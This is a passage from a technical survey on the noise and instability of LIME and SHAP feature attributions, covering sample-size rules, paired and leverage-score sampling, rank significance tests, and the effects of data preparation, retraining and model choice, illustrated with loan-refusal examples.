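5. Otherwise, calculate a larger sample size, generate that many perturbations and start again.

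With the correlations $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ and the variances and covariance defined earlier, the probability is

$$p = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat c_1-\hat c_2}{\sqrt{2(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\sigma_{12})/n}}\right)$$

The fraction is the gap between the features divided by its typical change from one run to the next. If the gap stays the same, the fraction grows with $\sqrt{n}$, which gives the new sample size:

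$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

$Z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$, and $Z_p$ is the same for $p$. For $\alpha = 0.05$, $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645. If 1,000 perturbations give $p = 0.20$, then $Z_p$ is 0.842 and S-LIME needs about 3,800. The number rises steeply as the features get closer:

| Estimated chance of reversal at 1,000 perturbations | Perturbations needed for 5% |
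|---|---|
| 10% | 1,650 |
| 20% | 3,820 |
| 40% | 42,200 |
| 49% | 4.3 million |

If two features are equally important, the observed gap between them is noise and shrinks as the sample grows, so the test normally keeps failing. The analyst therefore sets a maximum sample size. When the calculated sample size exceeds this maximum, S-LIME runs one last time at the maximum without testing and selects whichever feature is ahead. Unless the software records that it reached the maximum, a reader can't tell this arbitrary selection from a clear result.

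Near-ties between features can make their selection order unstable, even in very simple models. Zhou and colleagues applied LASSO to an exact linear formula with three independent features, whose coefficients were 1, 0.75 and 0.7. With 1,000 rows, about 20% of runs selected the third feature before the second. S-LIME's test could not separate those two features with 1,000 rows, but it could with more.

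They compared S-LIME with ordinary LIME on 50 cases from each of the tumour and sepsis datasets, running each method 20 times per case. The average overlaps were:

| Leading features compared | Tumours, LIME | Tumours, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
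| 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

For the two sepsis patients in the earlier table, S-LIME raised the overlaps from 0.17–0.37 to 0.78–1.0. For the tumour case, S-LIME selected the same top four features in every run. Fifth place went to one of two features with nearly equal effects, and the overlap of 0.85 means that one of them was selected in about 14 of the 20 runs.

The comparison is unequal because LIME had 1,000 perturbations, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the tumours and 100,000 for sepsis. LIME might have done as well with the same number. S-LIME adds a way to find out how many perturbations a particular case needs, which varies a lot even within one dataset. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the tumour forest with a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, the top-five overlap was only 0.67 with up to 100,000 perturbations. With a small neural network, it was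 1.0 with up to 10,000.

### Sampling coalitions in pairs

The improvement to SHAP that takes the least computation is to sample coalitions in pairs. Whenever KernelSHAP draws a coalition, it also evaluates the *complement*, which contains the features the coalition leaves out.

In the three-feature example, the complement of A is BC. On its own, A adds 0.20, which is too low because B isn't there to reinforce it. Added to BC, it contributes 0.40, which is too high because A gets credit for the whole interaction. The regression averages the two to 0.30, close to the Shapley value of 0.292. If the sample also contains B and its complement AC, the regression gives B 0.25 and C the remaining 0.05. An unpaired sample could contain only the low values or only the high ones.

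The remaining error comes from a small three-way interaction. If the output with all three features were 0.75 instead of 0.80, that interaction would be zero, and the same four coalitions would give the exact Shapley values of 0.275, 0.225 and 0.05.

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that paired KernelSHAP is exact whenever features interact only in pairs and the sample is large enough to determine the scores. For 16 features, 15 suitably chosen coalitions and their complements are enough, out of 65,536 possible coalitions. The result applies to the log-odds from boosted trees at most two splits deep, but not to the probabilities calculated from those log-odds.

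Similarly, PermutationSHAP gives the exact answer from one order of arrival and its reverse if features interact only in pairs. It also has an advantage when a group of features does not interact with the rest, because any single order gives the group the correct total. In one example with five features, two interacted only with each other, and PermutationSHAP got both exactly right from one order and its reverse, while KernelSHAP was slightly off even with 100 pairs of coalitions. However, PermutationSHAP gave one of the other three features a value of 1.48 instead of 0.60.

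With ten features, an order and its reverse require 20 evaluations of $v$, while a pair of coalitions requires two. In a ten-feature example, Mayer and Wüthrich found that PermutationSHAP was more precise than KernelSHAP when both used the same number of pairs, but less precise when both used the same number of evaluations.

How much pairing helps on real data depends on the model. Covert and Lee measured how many samples KernelSHAP needed to reach the same accuracy with and without it, for 100 cases from each of four datasets:

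| Dataset | Reduction in samples from pairing |
|---|---|
| German credit | 13.7 times |
| Census income | 12.7 times |
| Bank marketing | 7.4 times |
| Breast cancer genes | 2.5 times |

The average is about nine, which means the typical error falls to a third without extra model runs. Mayer and Wüthrich also proved that the variance of ordinary KernelSHAP falls in proportion to $1/n$, as Covert and Lee had observed but could not prove.

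### Better weights, leverage scores and background rows

Random draws also distort the weights in the regression. Two coalitions of the same size should count equally, but if KernelSHAP happens to draw one of them three times and the other once, the first counts three times as much. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, describe a correction. If $p_S$ is the probability of drawing coalition $S$ and the sample contains $L$ draws, each coalition in the sample gets a weight proportional to

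$$\frac{p_S}{1-(1-p_S)^L}$$

The denominator is the chance that $S$ appears at least once. With 16 features and 1,000 draws, a coalition of one feature is almost certain to appear, so it keeps its ordinary weight. A particular coalition of eight features has a 0.3% chance of appearing, so if it does, its weight is multiplied by about 340 to make up for similar coalitions that are missing.

In earlier experiments by Olsen and Jullum, pairing combined with this correction needed 5% to 50% as many coalitions as standard KernelSHAP to reach the same accuracy. An explanation like Alice's, which used 1,024 coalitions, would then need roughly 50 to 510.

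*Leverage-score sampling* changes which coalitions KernelSHAP is likely to draw. In a regression, a row's leverage measures how much its outcome influences its own fitted value. In the Shapley regression, a coalition's leverage is one divided by the number of coalitions of the same size, so every size gets an equal share of the draws. With 16 features, each of the 15 sizes gets 6.7%. Ordinary KernelSHAP takes 16% of its draws from coalitions of one feature and under 4% from coalitions of eight, even though 12,870 coalitions have eight features.

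Musco and Witter, who proposed the method in 2024, proved that the number of coalitions needed for a given accuracy grows only slightly faster than the number of features. Their guarantee applies to the overall error in the scores, so features with nearly equal scores can still switch ranks.

None of this affects the noise from background rows, which CTE addresses by choosing the rows more carefully. It repeatedly splits the full dataset into two similar halves and keeps one. It measures similarity by the *maximum mean discrepancy*, the largest difference between the two sets' averages for any function in a chosen class of smooth functions. The value function is an average of the model's output over the background rows, so a small discrepancy should keep it accurate if the output changes smoothly. The argument is weaker for a decision tree, whose output jumps.

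In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, CTE helped on some datasets, but many changes in rank remained. Reusing one saved set of background rows makes reruns agree but, like a fixed seed, doesn't show how much the results would change with other rows.

### Knowing when to stop

A fixed number of sampled coalitions is more than some applicants need and too few for others. Covert and Lee suggest sampling until the largest standard deviation among the scores is below a fraction $t$, such as 0.01, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. For ordinary KernelSHAP, they estimate the standard deviations by computing several separate explanations from small batches of coalitions and scaling their spread down to match the full sample size.

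The same figures predict how long the run will take. Suppose the scores range from −0.02 to 0.06, and after 1,000 coalitions the largest standard deviation is 0.004. That is 5% of the range, five times the 1% limit, so the explanation needs about 25 times as many coalitions, or 25,000. In tests, early forecasts were somewhat too high and became more accurate as the run continued.

Features can still change rank between runs when this criterion is met. At the example's limit, a standard deviation of 0.0008, two features whose true scores differ by 0.001 would come out in the wrong order in about 19% of runs if their errors are independent.

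The shapr software by Jullum and colleagues applies a similar rule to many predictions at once, but it checks only the median, so sampling can stop while almost half of the explanations are still too noisy. The explanation for someone like Alice could easily be one of them. The software also reports a standard deviation for every score, which analysts can use to look for such cases.

### Testing which ranks are secure

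Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test the ranking using the scores and standard errors from a single explanation. Their procedure first tests whether the top-scoring feature truly ranks highest. If it passes, the procedure tests the second feature against all those below it, and continues down the ranking until a test fails. It returns a number $K$ such that the top $K$ ranks are all correct with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

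The leading feature has an unfair advantage in such a test, because the highest score in a noisy list is often there partly by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker correct for this by calculating how surprising its lead would be given that it came first. When the runner-up is the hardest rival to rule out, the test simplifies to

$$\frac{\hat\phi_1-\hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}} > Z_{\alpha/2}$$

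where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard errors of the two scores. At the 5% level, the right-hand side is 1.96. Take the refusal with scores of 0.30 for savings, 0.12 for income, 0.11 for age and 0.10 for loan duration, and suppose each has a standard error of 0.01. A lead must then exceed 0.028. Savings passes easily, but income leads age by only 0.01, so $K$ is 1. Verifying second place would take nearly eight times as many samples.

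A related test checks whether the set of top features is correct, regardless of order. This suits a bank that lists its reasons without ranking them.

To check the error rates, Goldwasser and Hooker trained neural networks on five datasets with 12 to 30 features and picked 30 test inputs from each. They explained every input 50 times with KernelSHAP and 50 times with an older method that samples coalitions separately for each feature. They took the most common ranking as the truth and counted how often a verified ranking or set was wrong. Even for the worst input, the error rate was at most 4% at the 5% level, 8% at the 10% level and 12% at the 20% level. Runs that verified nothing counted as correct, which lowers these rates.

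For more than a quarter of the inputs in the German credit data, the procedure could not confirm even the top feature at the 5% level. It verified a median of one rank per input, or two at the 20% level, and at most six. These numbers depend on the sampling budget, so an unverified rank doesn't mean that the features were tied. But a bank that printed four ranked reasons from these runs would usually have had statistical support for only one.

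When too few ranks are secure, continuing to sample and test until enough of them pass makes false positives more likely, because each extra test gives a rank another chance to pass by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker propose two algorithms designed to control this problem.

*StableSHAP* concentrates on the features whose order is unclear. It estimates each feature separately, and when it cannot separate two of them, it discards their samples and draws new ones. If $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the standard deviations of single samples, each feature needs about

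$$n'=\left(\frac{Z_{\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2(s_i^2+s_j^2)$$

A gap of 0.01 with standard deviations of 0.1 requires about 770 samples at the 5% level. For one person in the census data, marital status led so clearly that StableSHAP needed only its first 100 samples. Discarding the old samples before each retest keeps their random errors from affecting the new result, although each retest is still another chance of error. In experiments with error limits of 10% and 20%, the highest error rates exactly matched those limits.

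*SPRT-SHAP* uses KernelSHAP, keeps all its samples, and applies the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for data that arrive gradually. The test divides the likelihood of the data if one feature truly ranks above another by their likelihood if it doesn't. It verifies the order only when this ratio passes a threshold, which is 16 for an error limit of 5% and a 20% allowance for missing a real difference.

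SPRT-SHAP made fewer errors, with an error rate of at most 8% even when the limit was 20%, but it often ran out of samples. It failed to verify the order of the top five features in nine of ten settings, though on every dataset it could verify which features were in the top five.

The same approach works for LIME. Goldwasser and Hooker adapted S-LIME by dividing the error limit by the number of features to select, since each selection involves another test. The errors stayed within the limits, but the procedure could not verify the top five features on two of the five datasets. For nearly tied features, "not verified" is more useful than the untested choice S-LIME makes when it reaches its maximum sample size, because the analyst can report the features as tied.

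These tests treat the background rows as fixed. KernelSHAP had no sampling error on Give Me Some Credit, so a rank test would have verified every rank that wasn't an exact tie, even though new background rows often changed the top feature. A rank test could account for the choice of background rows, because each SHAP score is an average over those rows and the variation between them gives the score a standard error.

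## How much do settings, nearby inputs and retraining change an explanation?

Two analysts can get different explanations of the same refusal even after removing all sampling noise. One of them may have grouped ages into bands, explained a nearly identical applicant, or retrained the model with a new seed. Like the kernel width and the background rows, these choices change the quantity that LIME or SHAP estimates, so using more perturbations or coalitions won't make the results agree.

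### Replacing exact ages with age bands

Patel's experiment shows how much a routine step in data preparation can matter. The model was a fixed forest of 200 trees that used 12 census features to predict whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. Patel replaced exact ages with the midpoints of three, five or ten age bands, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people. With three bands of equal width, everyone under about 41 was given an age of 29.

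Patel explained the same 120 people under every condition, three times each with KernelSHAP and five times each with LIME. LIME's own binning was off, because it would have grouped the ages in the unaltered data too. This table compares the typical change in the score for age with each method's noise floor, so a value of 1 means that the bands changed the score as much as a rerun does:

| Age bands | KernelSHAP, change ÷ noise floor | LIME, change ÷ noise floor | People whose predicted class changed | People with a large change in SHAP's age score but the same class |
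|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% | 52% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17 | 1.15 | 1.7% | 90% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% | 85% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.8% | 45% |

KernelSHAP's score for age changed by more than its noise floor in all six conditions, and LIME's did so in two. One of LIME's two results is marginal, because when Patel measured the score as a share of the total attribution, the change exceeded LIME's noise floor only in the condition with three equal-width bands. On this measure, KernelSHAP's score moved 3 to 14 times as far as LIME's, while LIME's scores varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as KernelSHAP's between repeats.

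The top three features typically stayed the same in every condition, so a bank that lists three reasons would usually send the same list with or without the age bands. If it also reported how much each reason counted, those numbers would change, since three equal-width bands moved age's share of the total by about five percentage points under SHAP. Checking the forest's accuracy would not have revealed this, because its ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, never fell below 0.910, compared with 0.914 for exact ages.

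It would be easy to conclude that SHAP reacts to the way somebody wrote down an age, but the experiment can't show that. A 40-year-old in the three-band condition reaches the forest as a 29-year-old. KernelSHAP builds its rows by mixing her values with those of background people, and rounding the ages before or after the mixing gives the same rows. If $q$ is the rounding, $f$ the forest, $x$ the person and $B$ the background data, then

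$$\text{SHAP}(f\circ q,\; x,\; B)=\text{SHAP}(f,\; q(x),\; q(B))$$

The left side is the forest with rounding built in, applied to the real person. The right side is the original forest, applied to a 29-year-old and a background with rounded ages. Patel proved that the two are equal and found no numerical difference between them in a check on 12 people. Freezing the forest fixes its parameters, but its input still changes. That change of input is the same as the change of representation here, so no analysis of the results could separate their effects.

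The equation doesn't hold for LIME, which samples exact ages and fits a straight line to the stepped predictions that result when the forest rounds them. A line that spans several steps may look much like a line through the original curve, which would explain LIME's small response. LIME can also absorb a shift in the prediction in its intercept, whereas SHAP has to distribute it among the features, and this could explain the small response too. Or LIME's noise may hide a larger effect. Patel couldn't distinguish between these explanations and suggests making LIME's kernel narrower than the bands, which should reveal the effect if the straight line is the cause. Until someone tries this, LIME's small response is a poor reason to prefer it, and even then, one feature in one forest is limited evidence for comparing the methods.

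### Dividing a page into regions

Before LIME can explain how a model classifies an image, someone has to choose which regions of the image to treat as features. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) varied this choice for a neural network that sorts scanned pages into 16 types. They explained its classifications of invoices, budgets and forms, three types it often confuses. For each way of dividing a page, they kept the regions fixed and reran LIME with new perturbations.

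The usual algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, were designed for photographs and group neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The alternatives included a plain grid and the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text.

| Regions | Spearman correlation between reruns | $R^2$ of the surrogate | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
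| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The insertion score tests whether LIME found regions that affect the network's prediction. It starts with every region masked, restores them from the most important to the least, and averages the network's confidence across these steps.

The number of regions seems to affect agreement between reruns at least as much as whether the regions match the document's structure, which Telnoff and colleagues credit for the better results. The 4 × 4 grid gave the most consistent explanations even though it does not follow the layout of the text, and adding a fine grid around the text boxes made reruns less consistent than they were with SLIC. With more regions, LIME estimates more coefficients from the same number of perturbations, so part of this difference is sampling noise.

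The text boxes' higher insertion score than the 4 × 4 grid is harder to explain by numbers alone. Part of the reason may be that using only the text boxes as regions leaves out the page background. Adding everything outside the boxes as one extra region cut the insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18.

The choice of regions also affects which faults an analyst can see. Many pages in this dataset carry a printed identification code that reveals the document's type, and earlier research had found that networks rely on it. In a sample of 60 pages, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15. On those 15 pages, LIME with SLIC ranked the code in the top five on five pages, and its average rank on the other ten was about 39. A SLIC region often merges the small code with the blank paper around it, and using more perturbations can't separate them. The comparison favours the text boxes because it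 leaves out any page where SLIC found the code and the text boxes missed it.

### Measuring change between similar inputs

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed measuring input stability with a local version of the *Lipschitz constant*, which bounds how fast a function can change. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of attributions for input $x$, the measure is

$$L(x)=\max_{0<\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\frac{\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert}{\lVert x'-x\rVert}$$

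The fraction is the change in the explanation divided by the change in the input. $L$ is the largest value of this fraction over all inputs $x'$ within a small distance $\epsilon$, so it reflects the worst neighbour, not the typical one.

In the earlier linear model with a slope of 1, SHAP's ratio is 1 when the input moves from $x = 0.1$ to $x = -0.1$. LIME's coefficient changes from 3.33 to −3.33, so its ratio is about 33. LIME's ratio would exceed 3,000 if the two inputs were only 0.002 apart on either side of the bin boundary, and it would be zero, apart from noise, if they were in the same bin.

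Noise can seriously distort the ratio because the formula divides by the small distance between inputs. If each LIME coefficient has a standard error of 0.0065, as in the earlier example with 5,000 perturbations, two independent runs will typically differ by about 0.009. For inputs 0.001 apart, that difference gives a ratio of about 9, even if the noiseless explanations are identical. Taking the maximum over many neighbours makes this worse, because it selects the run in which noise raised the ratio most. Using the same random draws for both inputs removes much of the noise. Dividing LIME's noise floor by the distance between the inputs shows how large a ratio noise alone would produce.

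Some models treat similar inputs very differently. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that first splits one feature at 3. Inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, which may use entirely different features. If a bank's tree splits at savings of 500 and then checks income on one side and credit history on the other, applicants with savings of 499 and 501 can be refused for different reasons. An explanation method that gave both applicants a blend of the two reasons would have a lower $L$ but describe the tree less accurately.

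This argument doesn't apply to LIME's jump at the bin boundary, because the linear model behaves the same way on both sides. Stability is also still useful. *ExSum* accepts that erratic behaviour is harder to understand, because a reader can't easily generalise from one case to the next.

### Why useful advice sometimes has to jump

A refused applicant often wants *recourse*, a change she can make to get a better decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that explanations designed to provide recourse cannot always be stable.

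Attributions can be read as a direction in which to change the input, with a positive score meaning raise the feature and a negative score meaning lower it. They are *recourse sensitive* if everyone who can reach their goal within a distance $\delta$ would reach it by moving some distance in that direction. Robustness here means only that the explanation changes continuously with the input, which is a weaker requirement than a small $L$. Under mild conditions, for any goal that depends only on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

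The idea of the proof works with a single feature and the model $f(x)=x^2$. Suppose a user wants to raise the output by at least 0.5 and can change $x$ by at most 1.

1. Moving left by 1 changes the output by $(x-1)^2-x^2=1-2x$. This is enough if $x$ is at most 0.25.
2. Moving right by 1 changes it by $1+2x$, which is enough if $x$ is at least −0.25.
3. Below −0.25, only moving left works, so the attribution must be negative. Above 0.25, only moving right works, so it must be positive.
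4. A continuous attribution that goes from negative to positive must be zero somewhere between −0.25 and 0.25. But every user in that range can reach the goal, and a score of zero gives no direction.

SHAP avoids the jump on this model but fails as a guide to changing the input. With a background spread evenly between −1 and 1, its score is $x^2-\tfrac13$, which is continuous. At $x=0.5$ the score is −0.08. A user who decreased $x$ because the score is negative could not raise the output at all, although increasing $x$ would easily raise it.

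The same conflict can arise in lending. If a model approves short and long loans but refuses medium ones, some refused applicants should ask for a shorter loan and others for a longer one, so the advice has to switch somewhere in the middle. Fokkema and colleagues expect such cases with most models that aren't very simple, including linear models with a squared feature, decision trees and neural networks.

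They also tested existing methods on a checker that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background. A darker background would have fixed the contrast in two rejected pictures. For one, LIME with automatically chosen regions pointed to a useful change, but SHAP did not. For the other, every method produced a flat map that pointed to no useful change.

The conflict doesn't arise with a linear classifier, because the nearest approved input changes smoothly as the applicant changes. The same is true of some other models, provided that every point between two approved inputs is also approved. Otherwise, a bank can report a set of options, telling an applicant in the middle that either a shorter or a longer loan would be approved. If a method can provide only one direction, Fokkema and colleagues would prioritize recourse over stability.

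The theorem concerns attributions that people use as advice. SHAP's scores compare an applicant with the background data, and a positive score doesn't mean that raising that feature will help. The theorem therefore applies to a bank that uses the scores to tell applicants what to change, but not to an engineer who uses them to study a model.

### Training the same model again

Neural networks start from random weights, so retraining one on the same data can produce a different model. Bensmail (2026), in *EvoXplain*, measured how much this changes SHAP's explanations. For each of five ways of splitting the census data into training and test rows, Bensmail trained 200 networks that differed only in their random seeds. The comparison then worked as follows:

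1. Choose a set of test cases with predicted probabilities near 0.5.
2. Explain these cases with SHAP for every network, and average the results into one list of attributions per network.
3. Rescale the lists to the same length, so that only the relative sizes of the scores matter.
4. Look for clusters among the lists, and count them as a single cluster unless the separation passes a set threshold.

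The networks fell into two clusters in all five splits. Judging from the reported entropies, the smaller cluster held between 34% and 41% of the networks, so neither was rare. Accuracy was about 85% throughout. The average score for capital gains was strongly negative in one cluster and weakly negative in the other. For one person, a network from each cluster predicted a probability of 0.500, but their SHAP scores for capital gains, age, marital status and working hours differed. When Bensmail repeated the experiment with tumour data, all the networks formed one cluster.

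The procedure can find two clusters even when the models don't have two distinct ways of making decisions. Bensmail also fitted logistic regressions, which always give the same model for the same data and settings, to the tumour data and varied the strength of the penalty on large coefficients. The procedure again found two clusters, although the explanations changed continuously with the penalty. The clusters in the census data may also be close together. *EvoXplain* lists cosine similarities of 0.90 to 1.00 for the five splits, where 1 means the same direction. These probably compare the centres of the clusters.

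Bensmail's argument that SHAP has no noise because it is deterministic for a fixed model holds only if the software calculates the values exactly and uses the same background data each time. Averaging over many cases reduces any noise in the clusters, but the comparison for one person isn't averaged, so it would need an estimate of how much the values vary between repeated runs.

If the clusters are real, averaging explanations over many retrained networks is a poor remedy. Suppose savings scores 0.10 and income scores zero in half of the networks, and the reverse is true in the other half. Both features then average 0.05, a score neither has in any of the networks. Bensmail calls this average a ghost explanation and recommends reporting each cluster with its share of the networks.

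More training data may make explanations more consistent. *Can we Agree?* (2023) found that explanations of equally good models agreed more as the sample grew, though better performance did not always bring more agreement. Hwang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, as retraining had the largest effect on small datasets. But sample size alone doesn't determine agreement, since the tumour data has 569 cases and produced one cluster, while the census data has about 32,000 and produced two.

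### Different kinds of model, same decision

Switching to another kind of model can also change the reasons a bank gives applicants, even if every decision stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* reports 93,510 comparisons between models that predicted the same class, across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of them, the Spearman correlation between the two SHAP rankings was below 0.5. The disagreement was mostly between tree-based and linear models. In one example, both kinds of model rate a defendant as high-risk, but boosted trees give the most weight to prior convictions and logistic regression gives the most to age.

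Interactions between features are a large part of the reason. A linear model gives savings the same score whatever the applicant's income, but a tree can make savings matter only when income is low. The paper argues that more data won't close this gap if the real relationship contains interactions, because a linear model can't represent them.

Two models that predict the same class may still give very different probabilities. If one puts an applicant's risk at 0.51 and another at 0.99, both will refuse the applicant, but their SHAP scores must add up to different totals unless their average predictions differ by the same amount. Even if the models gave equal probabilities for every real applicant, their SHAP scores could differ, because SHAP also runs the models on mixtures of applicants and background rows. If their outputs matched on all those mixtures, their Shapley values would be identical,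 whatever kind of models they were. A difference in exact SHAP scores, computed with the same background, is therefore evidence of a real difference between the models. An explanation such as "your age was the main reason" thus depends on the bank's choice of model as much as on the applicant.

### Different methods, same model

LIME and SHAP can rank features differently even when the model is linear and neither method has any noise. Suppose the model has two features like the one in the earlier binning example, and an applicant's values are 0.1 and 4.9. LIME with four bins gives both features a score of 3.33, while SHAP gives the second a much higher score than the first.

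Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement among six explanation methods on four datasets, with models ranging from logistic regression to image networks. The methods often disagreed, whatever the kind of model or data. The researchers also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, asked which they would rely on, and found that they had no established, principled way of choosing between them.

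Their 2022 study could usefully be extended in light of Patel's noise floors. Comparing averages over several runs of each method, instead of single runs, would remove most of the noise. If the methods still disagree, as in the example with 0.1 and 4.9, the analyst has to decide whether to compare the applicant by bin, as LIME does, or by exact value, as SHAP does.

### When the model's own output is random

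Unlike the models discussed so far, a large language model can give different outputs for the same input, because it usually picks each word at random according to the words' probabilities. If a bank used one to approve or refuse applicants and ran LIME on its answers, the explanation could change between runs even with the same perturbations.

The earlier formula for LIME's standard error, $2.3\,s/\sqrt{n}$, gives the size of this effect. Suppose $s$, the standard deviation of the surrogate's errors, is 0.2 for the model's probability of refusal, but LIME receives only a yes or no drawn with that probability instead of the probability itself. Near a probability of one half, the draw adds a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.5$, raising the total to $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.5^2}=0.54$. With 5,000 perturbations, the standard error rises from 0.0065 to 0.0175. Two features with true coefficients of 0.06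 and 0.05 would then be ranked in the wrong order in about 34% of runs instead of 14%. Getting back to 14% would take about 36,000 perturbations.

If the developer provides the probability of "refuse", the analyst can avoid this extra noise by reading it directly. This is harder when the model writes out its reasoning first, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning it happened to produce. The analyst then has to estimate the probability from repeated answers.

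It may seem natural to ask about each perturbation several times and average the answers, but this is a poor use of a limited budget. With $B$ model runs and $m$ answers per perturbation, there are $B/m$ perturbations, and the variance of a coefficient is proportional to

$$\frac{s^2+\sigma^2/m}{B/m}=\frac{m s^2+\sigma^2}{B}$$

This is smallest at $m=1$, so each run should use a new perturbation. Repeated answers still help measure how much of the noise comes from the model itself. KernelSHAP already does some averaging, because it runs the model once per background row for every coalition. With 100 rows and independent answers, a standard deviation of 0.5 in single answers shrinks to 0.05 in each value of $v$.

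## Do the Shapley axioms make SHAP more trustworthy than LIME?

SHAP has a theoretical guarantee that LIME lacks, but the guarantee is limited. For a given value function, Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy a short list of axioms, which are rules for dividing a total fairly. With enough perturbations, LIME satisfies most of the same axioms. Shapley values computed from two different value functions can also satisfy all of the axioms and still give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Finally, the guarantee covers only exact Shapley values, not estimates from a sample of coalitions.

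### The four axioms

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The scores add up to the prediction minus the average output. | $\sum_i \phi_i = v(F)-v(\emptyset)$ |
| Symmetry | Two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score. | If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every $S$ without $i$ or $j$, then $\phi_i=\phi_j$ |
| Null player | A feature that adds nothing to any coalition scores zero. | If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i=0$ |
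| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of value functions are the same weighted sum of their scores. | $\phi_i(av+bw)=a\,\phi_i(v)+b\,\phi_i(w)$ |

In SHAP, efficiency is called *local accuracy*. Because a random forest averages its trees' predictions, linearity allows software to explain each tree separately and average the explanations.

To see why only one set of scores satisfies all four axioms, split the value function into pieces. Each piece belongs to a group of features and counts only when the whole group is present. In the three-feature example, A alone adds 0.20 and B alone adds 0.15, but together they add 0.50, so the pair has a piece of 0.15. The full breakdown is:

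| Group | Size of piece | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| A and B | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.292 | 0.242 | 0.067 |

The axioms determine every share. Features outside a group are null players for its piece, so they get nothing. Features inside the group are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency makes the shares add up to the piece. Linearity then requires adding the shares from all the pieces. Every value function splits up in this way, so if $m_T$ is the piece that belongs to group $T$, the only possible score is

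$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{m_T}{|T|}$$

Lundberg and Lee use a different list: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Missingness gives a score of zero to any feature absent from the input itself, so this axiom has no effect on a complete row. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before. They build on a theorem Peyton Young proved in 1985 and describe his remaining axiom, symmetry, as redundant.

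Symmetry is still needed if consistency means only this. Suppose a method always adds the features in the order A, C, B, which gives A 0.20, B 0.35 and C 0.05. These scores add up to 0.60, and they are consistent because each is the amount the feature adds to one particular coalition, so only symmetry rules the method out.

### LIME satisfies most of the axioms

The unweighted linear fit to the three-feature example gave scores of 0.2875, 0.2375 and 0.0625, which add up to 0.5875 instead of 0.60. The fit divides the piece for A and B equally, as the Shapley value does, but it gives A, B and C only a quarter each of their joint piece of 0.05. The remaining quarter, which no feature receives, is the missing 0.0125. As a result, the surrogate predicts a risk of about 0.74 for this applicant, while the model predicts 0.80.

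This fit breaks efficiency but satisfies symmetry, null player and linearity. LIME itself has much the same properties. Garreau and von Luxburg show that its coefficients converge to values that are linear in the model and zero for features the model doesn't use.

Their formula also implies that, for tables, LIME satisfies consistency in terms of its own bins and fails only local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee had written that LIME violates local accuracy, consistency or both. In the limit, a LIME coefficient is a positively weighted average of the feature's effects across different settings of the other features, so it can't fall if each of those effects rises or stays the same. Selecting a few features can also break linearity, because LIME may select different features for two models and for their sum.

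Lundberg and Lee started from LIME's regression and chose its kernel, error measure and penalty so that the coefficients would satisfy their three properties, rather than by rule of thumb. They derived squared error, no penalty and the Shapley kernel, which enforces efficiency by giving the empty and full coalitions infinite weight.

With three features, the other six coalitions have equal weights, so those two infinite weights are the only difference from the unweighted fit. They raise each score by about 0.004 and leave the ranking unchanged. With four features, the ranking can change. Suppose D adds 0.09 on its own, while A, B and C add 0.30 together but nothing unless all three are present:

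| | A, B and C, each | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.100 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Unweighted linear fit | 0.075 | 0.09 | 0.315 |

D ranks last by Shapley value and first by the linear fit. Efficiency matters if a bank wants its reasons to account for the whole prediction, but it doesn't prove that A is more important than D. That depends on how much credit A deserves for an effect it can't produce alone.

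### Two value functions, two unique answers

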